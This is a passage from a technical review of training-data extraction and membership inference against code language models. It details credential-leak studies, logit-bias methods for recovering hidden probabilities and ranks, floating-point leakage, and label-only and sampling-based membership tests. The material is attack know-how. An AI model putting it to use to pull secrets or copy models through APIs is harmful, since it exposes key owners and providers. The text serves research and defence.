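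The estimate is also misleading when $m$ is zero, as it is for a tool that returns only text. The rule would then use the ordinary probability even for a token that ranks first, so $b$ would be above zero. But greedy decoding would still reproduce a passage in which every token ranks first.

If the attacker can't change the top-k setting, more attempts eventually stop helping, because tokens outside the top k never appear. Liu and colleagues observed this with Llama-3.1-8B, an open model from Meta, on 50-token passages of web text. With top-k fixed at 40, the share of passages they could extract levelled off at about 1.5%, even with 100,000 attempts per passage.

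### Further training and API limits

Liu and colleagues also tested how much defences could reduce extraction from Llama-3.1-8B. They counted a passage as extractable if it was expected to take no more than about 4.3 billion attempts (32 bits) to obtain. That limit is so high that many of the passages they counted would be impractical for a real attacker to extract.

| Set-up | Extractable share |
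|---|---|
| Original model | 20% |
| After further training | 0.4% |
| After further training, with API limits | 0.03% |

The first part of the further training taught the model to follow instructions, and the second, ParaPO, was meant to make it less likely to repeat its training data word for word. Together they reduced the extractable share by a factor of 50. Limiting the probabilities that the API returned reduced it by another factor of 13.

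The second reduction depends partly on the estimate's assumption that attackers can't exploit hidden tokens. Limiting the list's length also can't have protected a passage whose tokens all still ranked first. Training can protect such a passage by changing the ranks.

These results come from BookSum, a collection of books and summaries, so the percentages may not apply to code. Liu and colleagues separately compared several kinds of training data and found that code and books were easier to extract than the rest.

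### Why a low membership risk can be misleading

A membership test estimates how much training on a passage changed the model's behaviour, whereas extraction depends only on how likely the model is to write the passage, whatever the reason.

If thousands of repositories have copied a well-known function, a model could learn it from any of them, so removing one repository from the training data would hardly change the model's output. A membership test on that repository would find almost no evidence that its copy was in the training data, even though the model could write the function on request. If the function's licence restricts copying, the owner may care about the output no matter which copy the model learned from.

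Memorisation of a random password can be easy to detect even when the password is hard to extract. Suppose training raises the password's probability from one in a trillion to one in a million. A tester with access to the model's probabilities could easily detect this millionfold increase, but an attacker would still need about a million attempts to extract the password.

Liu and colleagues make the first point formally, using differential privacy. The strength of that protection depends on a number, $\epsilon$, with smaller values meaning stricter privacy. If a model would write a passage with probability $p_0$ without having trained on it, training with differential privacy can raise that probability to at most about

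$$\frac{e^\epsilon}{e^\epsilon - 1 + 1/p_0}.$$

At a very strict $\epsilon$ of 0.1, a membership tester who starts with even odds can be right at most 52.5% of the time. But if $p_0$ is 0.8, the model may still write the passage up to 82% of the time. The formal proof compares upper limits on the two risks, so it doesn't by itself establish that the actual extraction risk is high. The example of the copied function does establish this, because a model that would write the function anyway will still write it after private training.

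Grigorenko and colleagues reduced the membership AUC of their JetBrains model from 0.901 to 0.606 with differentially private training, but they didn't measure extraction. When Liu and colleagues trained GPT-2 privately on Enron emails, extraction fell, but a stricter privacy setting didn't reduce it by orders of magnitude, especially for ten-token passages.

Their experiments also help explain why researchers disagree about whether membership scores predict extraction. On the fine-tuned GPT-2, scores based on plain loss predicted extraction fairly well, because a low loss means that the model gives the passage a high probability. Scores that adjust for how predictable the text already was predicted extraction less well. The comparison with a reference model was the best of the four membership tests they tried, but it had the weakest correlation with extraction. An auditor who checks only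 the passages with the highest membership scores could therefore miss some of the easiest to extract.

Two kinds of text were especially easy to extract in the Enron experiment. The first was simple, repetitive text, such as form emails and standard notices. The second was unusual text that had few similar texts in the data and whose continuation the model predicted with high confidence. Source code contains both kinds, such as licence headers and access keys.

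### Memorised credentials and plausible inventions

Access keys are useful for studying extraction because a model is very unlikely to guess one by chance. A Google API key has a fixed beginning followed by 35 characters, each with 64 possible values, which allows about $10^{63}$ combinations. If a model writes a key that appears on GitHub and wasn't in the prompt, it almost certainly learned it from a copy. But a model can also invent a string in the right format that was never a real key.

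In *Your Code Secret Belongs to Me*, Huang, Li and colleagues (2023) tested GitHub Copilot and Amazon CodeWhisperer, which both returned suggestions without probabilities at the time. They removed credentials from public code files and asked the tools to fill the gaps. Copilot produced 2,702 plausible credentials, but the researchers found only 200 of them on GitHub, 103 in their original context. They found 18 of the 129 that CodeWhisperer produced. Two keys worked in a live check, and both were examples from the documentation of Stripe, a payments company. Filters meant to block suggestions that matched public code had a limited effect.

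These tools have changed since then, so the counts don't measure what Copilot leaks today. But the study showed that people could obtain memorised credentials without seeing any probabilities.

In *Decoding Secret Memorization in Code LLMs Through Token-Level Characterization*, Nie, Xu and colleagues (2024) compared the token probabilities of real and invented keys. They used StarCoder2-15B, an open code model, and counted a key as real if it worked in a live check or appeared on GitHub as more than a usage example. The first few tokens of real keys usually had low probabilities. By the tenth step, the tokens of the 100 real Google keys all had probabilities above 0.9, while many tokens in invented keys had probabilities scattered between 0 and 0.9. The model seems to have spread its probability over many possible keys until it had generated enough of one to reproduce the rest from memory.

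An editor that hides probabilities makes it harder for an attacker to tell a real key from an invented one, but the model can still write both kinds.

Nie and colleagues then used this pattern to guide extraction from five open code models, with 1,200 prompts for each. They compared their method with two others:

| Method | What it uses | Real secrets found |
|---|---|---|
| Huang and colleagues' method | the top token at each step | 230 |
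| Beam search of width five | the top five tokens, with probabilities | 845 |
| Nie and colleagues' method | probabilities, key formats and a trained scoring model | 1,076 |

Beam search keeps several partial completions and extends each with its likeliest next tokens. At a width of five, it used only the top five tokens at each step, but it found 79% as many real secrets as the more elaborate method. A list of five tokens with their probabilities would therefore have been enough to extract hundreds of credentials. Part of the gap between the first two methods could come from their prompts, since Huang and colleagues' method supplied much more of the surrounding file.

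With the best method, 2,684 strings across the five models passed the filters for format and randomness, and 1,076 of them (40%) were confirmed to be real secrets. The largest group was Stripe test keys, which developers use to try out payments, so a count of real secrets doesn't measure the financial harm they could cause.

### What the first choice alone can reveal

In *Practical Secrets Extraction against Black-box LLMs* (Zhao, Jiang and colleagues, 2026), the researchers generated keys in the formats of five providers, placed them in short programs, and fine-tuned three open models on those programs, so they knew exactly which keys the models had been trained on. The attacker could see only the generated text and prompted the models with altered versions of the training code.

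| Model | Keys recovered by greedy decoding, out of 100 | Keys recovered by Zhao and colleagues' method |
|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-Coder-7B | 28.0 | 35.0 |
| Qwen2.5-Coder-7B | 30.0 | 35.0 |
| LLaMA-3-8B | 44.2 | 49.4 |

These are averages over the five providers. Greedy decoding recovered 80% to 89% as many keys as the full method. Results varied widely by key type, from three Stripe keys for DeepSeek-Coder to 59 Google keys for LLaMA.

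Fine-tuning on such a small set of examples probably made the keys much easier to recover than if they had appeared once in a web-scale collection. The attacker also had to contend with many made-up keys. In the method's best results, about 24% of the plausible Google keys were real, compared with only about 2% of the OpenAI keys.

Zhao and colleagues also tried their method on deployed models. They report two DeepSeek keys and one Google key from Qwen3-27B, one DeepSeek key from GPT-Codex 5.3, and two DeepSeek keys from Claude Haiku 4.5. All six keys appeared in public code on GitHub. The researchers did not check whether the keys still worked. Six examples are too few to estimate a leakage rate, but they suggest that models released well after Huang and colleagues' study can still reproduce credentials through text alone.

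### Code that a model would write anyway

For ordinary code, an exact match is weaker evidence of memorisation. Many programmers write the same loop to read a file, and a model can produce that loop without having memorised any one copy. It can also repeat code from its prompt. *Extractable Memorization From First Principles* (2026) gives an example of such repetition, in which ChatGPT exactly repeated both a Star Trek quotation that was probably in its training data and a piece of original prose that was not. The paper argues that researchers should test comparable text from outside the training data before treating a match as extraction.

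In *Detecting Functional Memorization in Code Language Models*, Meeus, Ramakrishna and colleagues (2026) compared each model with a reference model, usually an earlier version from before the training stage under study. They gave both models the first line of a function of 10 to 50 lines, with up to 250 tokens of earlier context, and had them complete it by greedy decoding. They counted a function as memorised only if the later model reproduced it and the reference model didn't.

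On one set of Python functions, OLMo-3-32B reproduced 1.6% almost word for word, but the reference model already reproduced 1.2%. After comparing the two models on each function, the researchers counted 0.5% as memorised. For Rust, the reference model reproduced up to 4.3% of functions. Without the comparison, most of these matches would have looked like memorisation from the later training.

Across all models and languages, 0.3% to 1.0% of the functions met this test. *Probabilistic "Copies" in Generative AI Models* (2026) gives a wider range from earlier research, 0.1% to 10% of training sequences, but notes that such figures are averages for particular models and procedures. Some passages are much easier to extract than others. In Meeus and colleagues' Python data, the functions OLMo-3-32B reproduced closely averaged 4.8 near-copies in the training data, compared with 0.2 for functions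 it reproduced in neither wording nor behaviour.

The comparison can undercount or overcount memorised functions. The reference model had already trained on some of the same code, so the method misses functions that model had memorised. The later model had also trained on much more than the functions under test, so some of its extra matches may come from better programming ability rather than memorisation.

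A model can also reproduce what a function does without copying its wording. Meeus and colleagues had an AI coding agent run the original and generated functions on the same inputs and compare the results. Between 0.3% and 3.4% of the functions behaved like the original on at least 80% of the inputs, even though their wording was quite different and the reference model's version failed the test. In one example, where the original contained fixed values for particular cities, the later model wrote the same rules in a new structure and matched 80% of the outputs, while the reference model matched none.

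An exact-match test and a filter that blocks verbatim copies would both miss that leak. A shorter list wouldn't prevent it, because the model wrote the function using only its top-ranked option at each step.

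## Can hidden ranks and probabilities be recovered?

A tester can recover hidden ranks and probabilities if the service lets users adjust the scores of individual tokens. Some model APIs allow this through a setting called logit bias, a user-chosen number that the service adds to a token's logit before applying softmax. Code editors usually lack this setting, so someone working only in an editor has to use cruder methods, such as requesting many suggestions or typing a token's first letters.

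### Bringing a hidden token into the list

In the `load_settings` example, `toml` has a logit of 5.80 and ranks seventh, so a five-item list omits it. Suppose the service returns log probabilities with the list, and the tester gives `toml` a bias of 5. Its logit rises to 10.80, which puts it first with a log probability of −0.365, a probability of about 69%. The log probability of `json` falls to −1.945, although its logit is still 9.22.

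The tester can undo the effect of the bias by comparing `toml` with a token that received none. Let $z_i$ be the original logit of token $i$, $z_R$ the logit of the reference token, $B$ the bias on token $i$, and $S$ the sum of the exponentials of all the logits after the bias. The returned log probabilities are

$$y_i = z_i + B - \ln S, \qquad y_R = z_R - \ln S.$$

Subtracting the second from the first removes $S$, which the tester doesn't know:

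$$z_i - z_R = y_i - y_R - B.$$

With `json` as the reference, this gives −0.365 + 1.945 − 5 = −3.42, which is the original gap between 5.80 and 9.22. An ordinary request without the bias returns a log probability of −0.78 for `json`. The log probability of `toml` is therefore −0.78 − 3.42 = −4.20, a probability of 1.5%.

Carlini, Paleka and colleagues (2024), in *Stealing Part of a Production Language Model*, used this method on OpenAI's models to try to copy the last layer, the matrix that produces the logits. The paper's printed equation has the sign of $B$ reversed. Yang and Wu (2024), in *A Fingerprint for Large Language Models*, propose a similar calculation to check whether a service is running a stolen model.

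The recovered 1.5% gives a membership tester only the loss that truncation had hidden. The tester still has to judge whether that loss is lower than it would be if the model had not been trained on the code. Li and colleagues found that perplexity is a weak test on code models even when every probability is available, and recovering the hidden probabilities would not make it any stronger.

Logit bias doesn't make extraction easier to prove, because a large enough bias can make a model write almost any token. A match that the tester forced this way is not evidence of memorisation.

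### How many queries it takes

If the service returns five tokens and the tester keeps one as the reference, each query reveals four others. CodeGPT has a vocabulary of 50,234 tokens, so recovering every logit at one position takes about 12,559 queries. A file of 1,000 tokens would take more than 12 million queries.

A loss test needs only the true token's probability at each position. The tester can make an ordinary request first, then send a second one with a bias only if the true token is missing from the list. In Wan and colleagues' toy example, this would take three extra queries for the five positions. A 1,000-token file would need at most 2,000 queries in total.

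The tester must also choose a suitable bias. If it is too small, the token stays off the list. A very large bias causes trouble when the list has no room for a reference token. The tester can then calculate the original probability $p$ from the biased probability $p'$ alone:

$$p = \frac{p'}{e^B(1-p') + p'}.$$

In the example, $p'$ is 0.694 and $B$ is 5, which again gives 0.015. But with a bias of 100, $p'$ would be so close to 1 that rounding would lose the information in $1-p'$. *Query-Based Adversarial Prompt Generation* (2024) avoids this by estimating the token's probability in advance and using the negative logarithm of the estimate as the bias. For `toml`, the bias would be 4.2, which raises its probability to about 50%. A membership tester could get such an estimate from a shadow model. According to the same paper, OpenAI's API applies one set of biases to a whole generation, so a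 bias that suits one position may not suit the next.

A recovered probability also narrows down the token's rank. The five visible tokens leave 12% of the probability for the rest, so at most eight hidden tokens can have 1.5% or more each. `toml` must therefore rank between sixth and 13th.

To find the exact rank of `toml`, the tester can give the five visible tokens a large negative bias, and the next five will take their places. `toml` then appears second, so it ranks seventh overall. This works even when the list has no probabilities. Finding a token at rank 114, like `StringIO` in Wan and colleagues' example, would take 23 lists. According to Carlini and colleagues, OpenAI's API accepted biases for up to 300 tokens per request, each between −100 and 100. With lists of five, a tester could have seen as far as rank 305.

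Finlayson, Ren and Swayamdipta (2024), in *Logits of API-Protected LLMs Leak Proprietary Information*, found a shortcut for recovering a model's output over the whole vocabulary at many positions. A model calculates its logits from a much shorter list of numbers, so the logits of some tokens determine the rest. An attacker first collects as many full outputs as there are numbers in the short list. The paper estimates that this preparation would cost about $512 for a model with 100,000 tokens and a short list of 4,096 numbers. Each further output would take about 800 calls instead of 25,000. The preparation is needed only once per model, and the attacker can share the result.

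By their estimates, an inconsistent API also increases the number of calls needed. OpenAI's API sometimes gave slightly different probabilities for the same request. They estimated that if it switched among four versions of the output, a full recovery without the shortcut would take 133,000 calls.

### What providers changed

Probabilities used to be easier to get from OpenAI's API, because users could combine two settings, `echo` and `logprobs`, to see the log probability of every token in their own prompt. Someone testing whether a file was in the training data could have calculated the loss on the whole file in one request, if the file was short enough. Carlini and colleagues report that OpenAI stopped allowing the combination in 2023.

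The researchers told the affected providers about the logit-bias method in December 2023. According to their blog post, *Stealing Part of a Production Language Model* (2024), Google changed its API after the 90-day disclosure period and OpenAI followed on 3 March 2024. OpenAI's logit bias now affects which token the model picks, but not the log probabilities the API returns. One user soon reported in *Logit_bias does not work now*, a thread on OpenAI's developer forum, that a bias of 100 no longer changed the returned values. Another wrote in *Does logit_bias remove tokens from top_logprobs?* that negative biases no longer removed tokens from the list.

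With this change, a bias of 5 would still make the model write `toml`, but the list would show the same tokens and log probabilities as before. A chosen token outside the top 20 gets only the placeholder value, so forcing it into the text doesn't reveal its score.

OpenAI's help page *Using logit bias to alter token probability with the OpenAI API* still lists biases from −100 to 100 for supported models. That leaves the token the model picks as the tester's only useful observation.

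### Recovery from the chosen token

Morris, Zhao and colleagues (2023), in *Language Model Inversion*, had already shown how to recover scores from the chosen token. They were trying to reconstruct hidden prompts, but a membership tester could use the same procedure. At temperature 0, the model always picks the token with the highest score. The tester looks for the smallest bias that makes the hidden token win:

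1. With a bias of 3 on `toml`, the model still picks `json`.
2. With a bias of 4, it picks `toml`, so the gap between their logits is between 3 and 4.
3. With 3.5 it picks `toml`, and with 3.25 it picks `json`, so the gap is between 3.25 and 3.5.
4. The tester keeps halving the range until it closes in on 3.42.

Finding the gap to within 0.01 takes 14 queries, starting from a range of 0 to 100. If the service also returns the ordinary log probability of `json`, the tester can subtract the gap to get −4.20 for `toml`. *Better Language Model Inversion by Compactly Representing Next-Token Distributions* (Nazir, Finlayson and colleagues, 2025) describes this combination as possible with OpenAI's API, a year after the change. Without any log probabilities, the tester learns only the gap and would need the gaps for the whole vocabulary to calculate a probability.

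Carlini and colleagues measured how many queries different methods needed, and how many bits of the recovered logits agreed with the true ones:

| What the service reveals | Method | Queries per logit | Bits of precision |
|---|---|---|---|
| Top five log probabilities | four biased tokens and a reference | 0.25 | 23.0 |
| Top five log probabilities | five biased tokens, no reference | 0.64 | 11.5 |
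| Top log probability | lower the hidden token's logit by 1 | 1.0 | 6.1 |
| Chosen token | search for one token at a time | 10.0 | 7.2 |
| Chosen token | search for many tokens at once | 3.7 | 18.0 |

The method in the third row works without making the hidden token visible. Lowering the logit of `toml` by 1 frees some probability for the other tokens, which raises `json` from 46.0% to 46.4%. That increase is enough to calculate the probability of `toml`. OpenAI's change blocks this method and the two above it, because all three depend on log probabilities that reflect the bias. The last two methods still work but take more queries. At 3.7 queries per logit, CodeGPT's full vocabulary would take about 186,000 queries per position.

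Ranks are easier to obtain than scores. If the tester blocks `json` with a large negative bias, the model outputs `f` instead. After the tester has blocked six tokens in turn, the model outputs `toml`, so `toml` must rank seventh. Carlini and colleagues suggest, as one defence, replacing logit bias with a block-list of tokens. This would stop a tester from measuring the gaps between scores, but the tester could still use the block-list to find the ranking, one token at a time.

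### Rounding errors that reveal more of the score

All these methods recover differences between logits. If a model added 5 to every logit, its probabilities and choices would stay the same, so in exact arithmetic nobody could detect the change from outside. *Logit Leakage through Floating-Point Bias Addition* (Chen and Gong, 2026) found that rounding can reveal this common shift through the chosen tokens alone.

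Computers commonly store such scores as 32-bit floating-point numbers, which have gaps between them that double in size at each power of two. Chen and Gong give an example with two tokens whose logits are either 30 and 28, or 29.875 and 27.875. The difference is 2 in both cases, so the probabilities are identical. The tester adds 2 to the first token's logit and very slightly more than 4 to the second's. In the first case, both totals are about 32, where the gaps are wide enough for rounding to erase the excess. The tokens tie, and the first wins if the system's tie-breaking rule favours it. In the second case, both totals are just below 32, where the gaps are narrower, so rounding leaves some of the excess and the second token wins.

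By repeating such comparisons, they could recover the exact logits of two tokens in at most 52 queries. This limit depends on several assumptions:

- The user can set a separate bias for each token.
- The model always picks the highest score and breaks ties in a fixed order.
- The scores stay exactly the same when the user repeats a request.
- The service adds each bias in a single 32-bit operation with standard rounding.
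- The user knows a suitable range for the original scores.

The method needed more queries when the range was uncertain. An adaptive version, tested on the small model Qwen3-0.6B, succeeded on all 128 test inputs in each of three widely used serving programs, averaging about 118 calls per input. Chen and Gong ran those programs themselves, so the results don't show how many commercial services are affected. They also found that a service could hide the common shift by subtracting the highest logit from all the others before adding any bias.

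The discovery matters more for copying a model than for membership inference. Adding the same amount to every logit changes neither the ranks nor the probabilities, so the extra information does not improve the rank and loss tests described earlier.

### Taking the control away

Nazir and colleagues point out that a provider could block their attack by removing logit bias, but developers would lose a useful feature. Developers use logit bias to block unwanted words or steer the output, and *Frustratingly Simple Black-Box Adaptation of Language Models via Logit Bias* (2026) uses a learned set of biases to adapt models that users can reach only through an API. Some APIs have deprecated logit bias, but others still offer it.

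Finlayson and colleagues wrote in 2024 that they knew of no way to recover full outputs from an API without logit bias, but Carlini and colleagues warned that unrestricted temperature and top-k settings might also leak scores over a series of queries. The `load_settings` example suggests how this could work for ranks. The model can write `toml` only if top-k is at least 7. With top-k at 7 and a temperature of 2, 80 attempts would give a 99% chance of seeing it at least once. A tester who found that `toml` appeared at 7 but not at 6 would know it ranked seventh. For tokens much further down the ranking, the number of attempts needed would soon become impractical.

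### Repeated sampling in an editor

Editors typically offer none of these settings. A tester could modify the editor's client to add a logit bias to its requests, but this would help only if the server accepted it. If it doesn't, and the service samples its suggestions at random, the tester can request many suggestions at the same position and count how often each token comes first.

`toml` has a probability of 1.5%, so it would appear about 15 times in 1,000 suggestions. In 100 suggestions, it has a 22% chance of not appearing at all. `ast` has a probability of 2%, and to tell that it ranks above `toml`, a tester would need about 5,600 suggestions, the point at which the expected difference in their counts reaches two standard deviations. A token with a probability of one in 100,000 would take 100,000 suggestions on average to appear even once. The tester would have to repeat this sampling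 at every position in the file.

Morris and colleagues compared repeated sampling with their search on a simulated API. The search recovered useful scores in fewer queries because much of the information was in very unlikely words that sampling almost never produced. Rank tests have a similar problem, since their best evidence often comes from tokens the model predicts poorly.

Sampling also fails if the service always picks the most likely token or if its own top-k setting excludes the true token. If the client caches suggestions, a tester who counts what appears on the screen could count the same sample several times.

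Morris and colleagues conclude that the only foolproof way to protect a hidden prompt is to return only text, generated at temperature 0. That would defeat repeated sampling, but their own search works at temperature 0 if the user can set a logit bias, so the service would also have to withhold logit bias.

### Typing the first letters

Completion menus usually narrow as the programmer types, which suggests another way to find suggestions hidden below the cutoff. If the tester types `t` after `return`, the menu might drop `json`, `f` and the others and show `toml`. This is an inference from how such menus work, not a measured result, and what the method would reveal depends on where the filtering takes place.

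If the editor filters a list it has already received, typing letters reveals only what the server sent. If the server sent 20 tokens, typing `t` could bring one of them, such as `toml`, onto the screen, but it could not reveal the token ranked 21st.

A service could instead go back to the model's full ranking and return the five most likely tokens that begin with `t`, which would be more useful to a tester. In the example, none of the six tokens above `toml` begins with `t`, so `toml` would come first. If a model trained without the file ranked `toml` 40th, below two other tokens that begin with `t`, `toml` would come third on the filtered list. The ordinary menu would omit `toml` in both cases, but the filtered one would show a difference. To learn what that difference means, the tester would need to query the shadow models with the same letter.

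The service might also treat the typed letter as new code and run the model again. The model would then predict what follows `return t`, perhaps with `oml` as the next token. Its score for `oml` is not the original score for `toml`, because the input now includes the `t`.

Typing more letters makes the token easier to find but weakens the evidence. Almost any code model might suggest `toml` after `tom`, whether or not it trained on the file. A tester could instead type each letter of the alphabet separately and collect the top five tokens for each, up to 130 in all. But without probabilities, they couldn't merge the 26 lists into a single ranking, because they couldn't tell whether the first token under `t` ranked above the first under `s`.

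## What leaks when only one suggestion is visible?

Even a single visible suggestion can help show whether particular code was in a model's training data. An auditor can make small changes to the code before the cursor, request a suggestion after each one, and check how consistently the model returns the true continuation. Tests like this have worked well on open models that researchers fine-tuned themselves. The evidence is weaker for code from pretraining, the first round of training on a very large collection. None of the studies below tested a commercial editor.

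In the `load_settings` example, a tester might rename `path` or add an unused variable above the `return` line. A model that had memorised the file might keep suggesting `toml.load(f)` after every change, while one that had guessed `toml` from the surrounding code might switch to `json` after one of them.

### Testing classifiers by their labels alone

Choquette-Choo, Tramèr and colleagues (2021), in *Label-Only Membership Inference Attacks*, developed this approach for classifiers, mostly of images, that return a label without a confidence score. The simplest label-only test calls a sample a member if the model labels it correctly. With equal numbers of members and non-members, its accuracy is

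$$\frac{1}{2} + \frac{a_{\text{train}} - a_{\text{test}}}{2},$$

where $a_{\text{train}}$ and $a_{\text{test}}$ are the model's accuracy on training data and on new data. If a tester judged one token at a time by whether the first choice was right, Wan and colleagues' figures would give an accuracy of about 58% for the overfitted LSTM and 51% for CodeGPT.

This test can't distinguish between two samples that both get the right label, even if the model's confidence in them differs greatly. Choquette-Choo and colleagues distinguish them by measuring how far they must change each sample before its label flips. In logistic regression, a simple classifier with weights $w$ and offset $b$, the confidence in one of two labels is $\sigma(w \cdot x + b)$, where $\sigma$ is a function that rises from 0 to 1. The distance from a sample $x$ to the decision boundary, where the label flips, is $|w \cdot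 x + b| / \lVert w \rVert$. Anyone who can measure that distance therefore learns as much as they would from the confidence score. For example, a sample with 99% confidence is 5.4 times as far from the boundary as one with 70%.

The distance test also worked on neural networks, although they are more complicated. On CIFAR-100, a collection of small photographs, it was right 88.0% of the time, compared with 88.1% for a test that used the confidence scores and 83.5% for the simple test. On a related image collection, it needed about 2,500 queries per image to match the confidence-based test. Hiding the scores gave little protection. On a set of purchase records, a defence that distorted the scores but left the labels unchanged reduced the confidence-based test's accuracy from 86.1% to 50.0%, no better than guessing, but a label-only test that added random noise to the records stayed at 87.4%.

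These classifiers had overfitted badly. For the simple test to reach 83.5%, the CIFAR-100 model must have been 67 percentage points more accurate on its training images than on new ones, a far wider gap than CodeGPT's. The image results show how the method works but are a poor guide to how well it would work on code.

### Gotcha: one completion and a surrogate model

A code completion can be partly right, so a tester needs a way to measure how close it comes to the true code. *Gotcha! This Model Uses My Code!* trains a classifier to do this. The attacker sees only the target model's completions but already has part of its training data. The test, called Gotcha, follows the usual shadow-model procedure, except that the attacker trains the shadow model (the "surrogate" in the paper) on that part. The classifier separates code in the training data from code outside it using the code before the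 cursor, the completion and the true continuation, each converted into a list of numbers called an embedding.

With all three pieces, the classifier can account for how predictable the code is. Correctly completing an odd line is stronger evidence that the code was in the training data than correctly completing a common loop, which shows little.

The main target was CodeGPT, fine-tuned on a Java dataset called JavaCorpus. With another CodeGPT as the surrogate, the test correctly flagged 95% of members and wrongly flagged 10% of non-members. If one candidate in ten were a member, about half of the candidates it flagged would be members. Two earlier methods did little better than guessing on the same task.

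Those figures come from the most favourable case, in which the attacker knows the target's design and its original training data. The test identified fewer members when the surrogate was an LSTM or a plain transformer, or when the attacker knew less of the training data. It also did worse when the target used top-k sampling instead of beam search. Random sampling makes any one completion less reliable as evidence, although a tester could request several.

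Because the classifier reads the code itself, it could learn differences between the two groups that are unrelated to the model. Those differences can't explain the whole result, because the classifier performed worse when the researchers left out the completion.

Gotcha did much worse in a later comparison on Code Llama 7B. *Effective Code Membership Inference for Code Completion Models via Adversarial Prompts* reports AUCs of 0.58 and 0.56 for Gotcha on two datasets. At its threshold, Gotcha flagged about 35% of members and 40% of non-members, which is worse than random guessing. The paper attributes this to the surrogate model, which was trained on only 20% of the target's data and did not behave like the target.

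### AdvPrompt-MIA: twelve completions of the same code

The paper's own method, AdvPrompt-MIA, does without a surrogate. It queries the target with the original code and 11 altered versions, each containing one change that doesn't affect what the program does:

| Change | Example | Versions |
|---|---|---|
| A branch that never runs | `if False:` before a statement | 2 |
| An unused variable | `new_var = 739` | 2 |
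| A new name for a variable or function | `path` becomes `path_4080` | 2 |
| A debugging message | `print("Debug: Variable", v)` | 2 |
| A loop that never runs | `while False: pass` | 3 |

The test compares the embedding of each completion with that of the true continuation, which gives 12 similarity scores. A classifier receives those scores, their mean and their standard deviation. The standard deviation measures how much the scores vary between completions, and removing it hurt the test more than removing any other feature.

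The classifier also receives 13 features based on perplexity. The paper describes an attacker who sees only completions, but calculating perplexity requires token probabilities. If the target has to supply them, the full test needs more than the completion text. The researchers removed features one at a time, so their results don't show how well the similarity scores would work alone.

They fine-tuned five open models for five passes on problems from HumanEval and APPS, two benchmarks of programming tasks, and assumed that the attacker knew 20% of the members. The last four columns give the shares that the test flagged:

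| Model | HumanEval AUC | APPS AUC | HumanEval members | HumanEval non-members | APPS members | APPS non-members |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Code Llama 7B | 0.97 | 0.95 | 85% | 5% | 90% | 14% |
| DeepSeek-Coder 7B | 0.91 | 0.89 | 80% | 10% | 82% | 19% |
| StarCoder2 7B | 0.92 | 0.91 | 75% | 10% | 84% | 16% |
| Phi-2 2.7B | 0.92 | 0.85 | 90% | 25% | 79% | 21% |
| WizardCoder 7B | 0.95 | 0.81 | 75% | 5% | 76% | 25% |

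On Code Llama, the exact-match test GT-Match had AUCs of only 0.56 and 0.51. Checking whether the model reproduced the true code once was much less informative than measuring how its completions changed across the 12 prompts.

The HumanEval false positive rates are imprecise because the benchmark has 164 problems and at most 66 non-members were left for evaluation. On APPS, the members came from the benchmark's training half and the non-members from its test half, so the classifier may have picked up some difference between the halves. The researchers split HumanEval at random, which avoids this problem. For Code Llama, a classifier trained on APPS still had an AUC of 0.94 on HumanEval, so it must have learned something more general about how the model behaves on its training data. A classifier trained on HumanEval had an AUC of 0.78 on APPS.

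The attack was also less effective when the attacker knew fewer members in advance. The AUC for Code Llama on APPS fell from 0.95 with 20% of the members known to 0.79 with 5%. However, classifiers trained on one model generally worked on another, so an outsider could fine-tune an open model to get labelled examples. Even then, the false positive rates would make accusations unreliable. If one candidate in ten were a member, about 42% of the flags for Code Llama on APPS would be correct, and 25% of those for WizardCoder.

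### Counting words instead of reading probabilities

Two general methods from 2026 estimate the missing probabilities by sampling. One is SimMIA, from *Membership Inference on LLMs in the Wild* (Yi and Li, 2026), which samples the model's next word many times at each position in a text. It uses whole words because the tester may not know how the model divides text into tokens.

The share of samples that match the true word gives a rough estimate of its probability. With only ten samples, there is an 86% chance that `toml` won't appear, in which case the estimate is zero.

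SimMIA reduces this problem by giving partial credit for similar words. It calculates the cosine similarity between the embeddings of the sampled word and the true word, which is 1 for identical words and around 0 for unrelated ones. *Black-Box Membership Inference via Word-Level Probability Estimation* introduces WPMIA, which gives much less credit to weak matches:

| Cosine similarity | Credit in SimMIA | Credit in WPMIA |
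|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 1 |
| 0.8 | 0.90 | 0.37 |
| 0.5 | 0.75 | 0.08 |
| 0 | 0.50 | 0.007 |

The WPMIA column uses the paper's usual setting, which gives a sample with cosine similarity $c$ a credit of $e^{(c-1)/0.2}$. WPMIA averages this credit over the samples at a position to estimate the true word's probability. It then averages the logarithms of those estimates over the text, as a loss test averages log probabilities.

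Both methods also put other texts in front of the one under test. SimMIA compares the scores with and without a prefix made of known non-members. WPMIA uses a member prefix as well, and calculates

$$\frac{L_{\text{non}} - L_{\text{mem}}}{L_0},$$

where $L_{\text{non}}$, $L_{\text{mem}}$ and $L_0$ are the estimated average log-likelihoods after the non-member prefix, after the member prefix and with no prefix. A higher result counts as evidence of membership.

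These attacks take many queries. With $M$ samples per position, SimMIA needs about $2M$ samples for each word and WPMIA needs $3M$. At the usual setting of $M = 100$, a 1,000-word file would take about 200,000 samples for SimMIA and 300,000 for WPMIA. To save money on commercial models, the researchers used only ten samples per position and 32-word texts. WPMIA still needed 236,940 requests for 7,898 word positions, which cost $78 for Gemini 2.5 Flash and $267 for GPT-5-Chat.

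### Do the sampled estimates work on code?

Both papers include code from GitHub, which they tested on Pythia models with 160 million to 6.9 billion parameters. This code came from pretraining:

| Test | What the tester sees | AUC on GitHub code |
|---|---|---|
| Loss | probabilities | 0.84–0.88 |
| SimMIA | text | 0.81–0.86 |
| WPMIA | text | 0.87–0.91 |

Surprisingly, WPMIA did better than the loss test, which uses the real probabilities. This is probably because only WPMIA uses prefixes. On 32-word Wikipedia texts, its AUC was 0.59 without prefixes, 0.75 with the non-member prefix and 0.85 with both. When the researchers put six of the 14 prefix texts in the wrong group, the AUC fell to 0.49, so a tester needs reliable examples of both groups. The examples also need to resemble the text under test, since prefixes of GitHub code helped little with Wikipedia texts.

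The GitHub figures are probably too high because they come from the benchmark that left out non-members closely resembling the training data. The non-member prefix comes from ReCaLL, which did no better than guessing on Shi and colleagues' carefully matched data. Neither SimMIA nor WPMIA has a published result on that data.

The tests on commercial models have a similar weakness and did not involve code. Yi and Li used Wikipedia text from 2015 and 2016 as members and text from 2025 as non-members, so the age of the text could account for some of their success. They report an AUC of 0.87 for SimMIA on Claude Haiku 4.5. The WPMIA researchers got 0.61 when they ran SimMIA on the same model and benchmark, and 0.66 with their own method. WPMIA did better on GPT-5-Chat, scoring 0.91, but the gap of 0.26 between the two SimMIA results is a reason not to rely heavily on any one of these figures.

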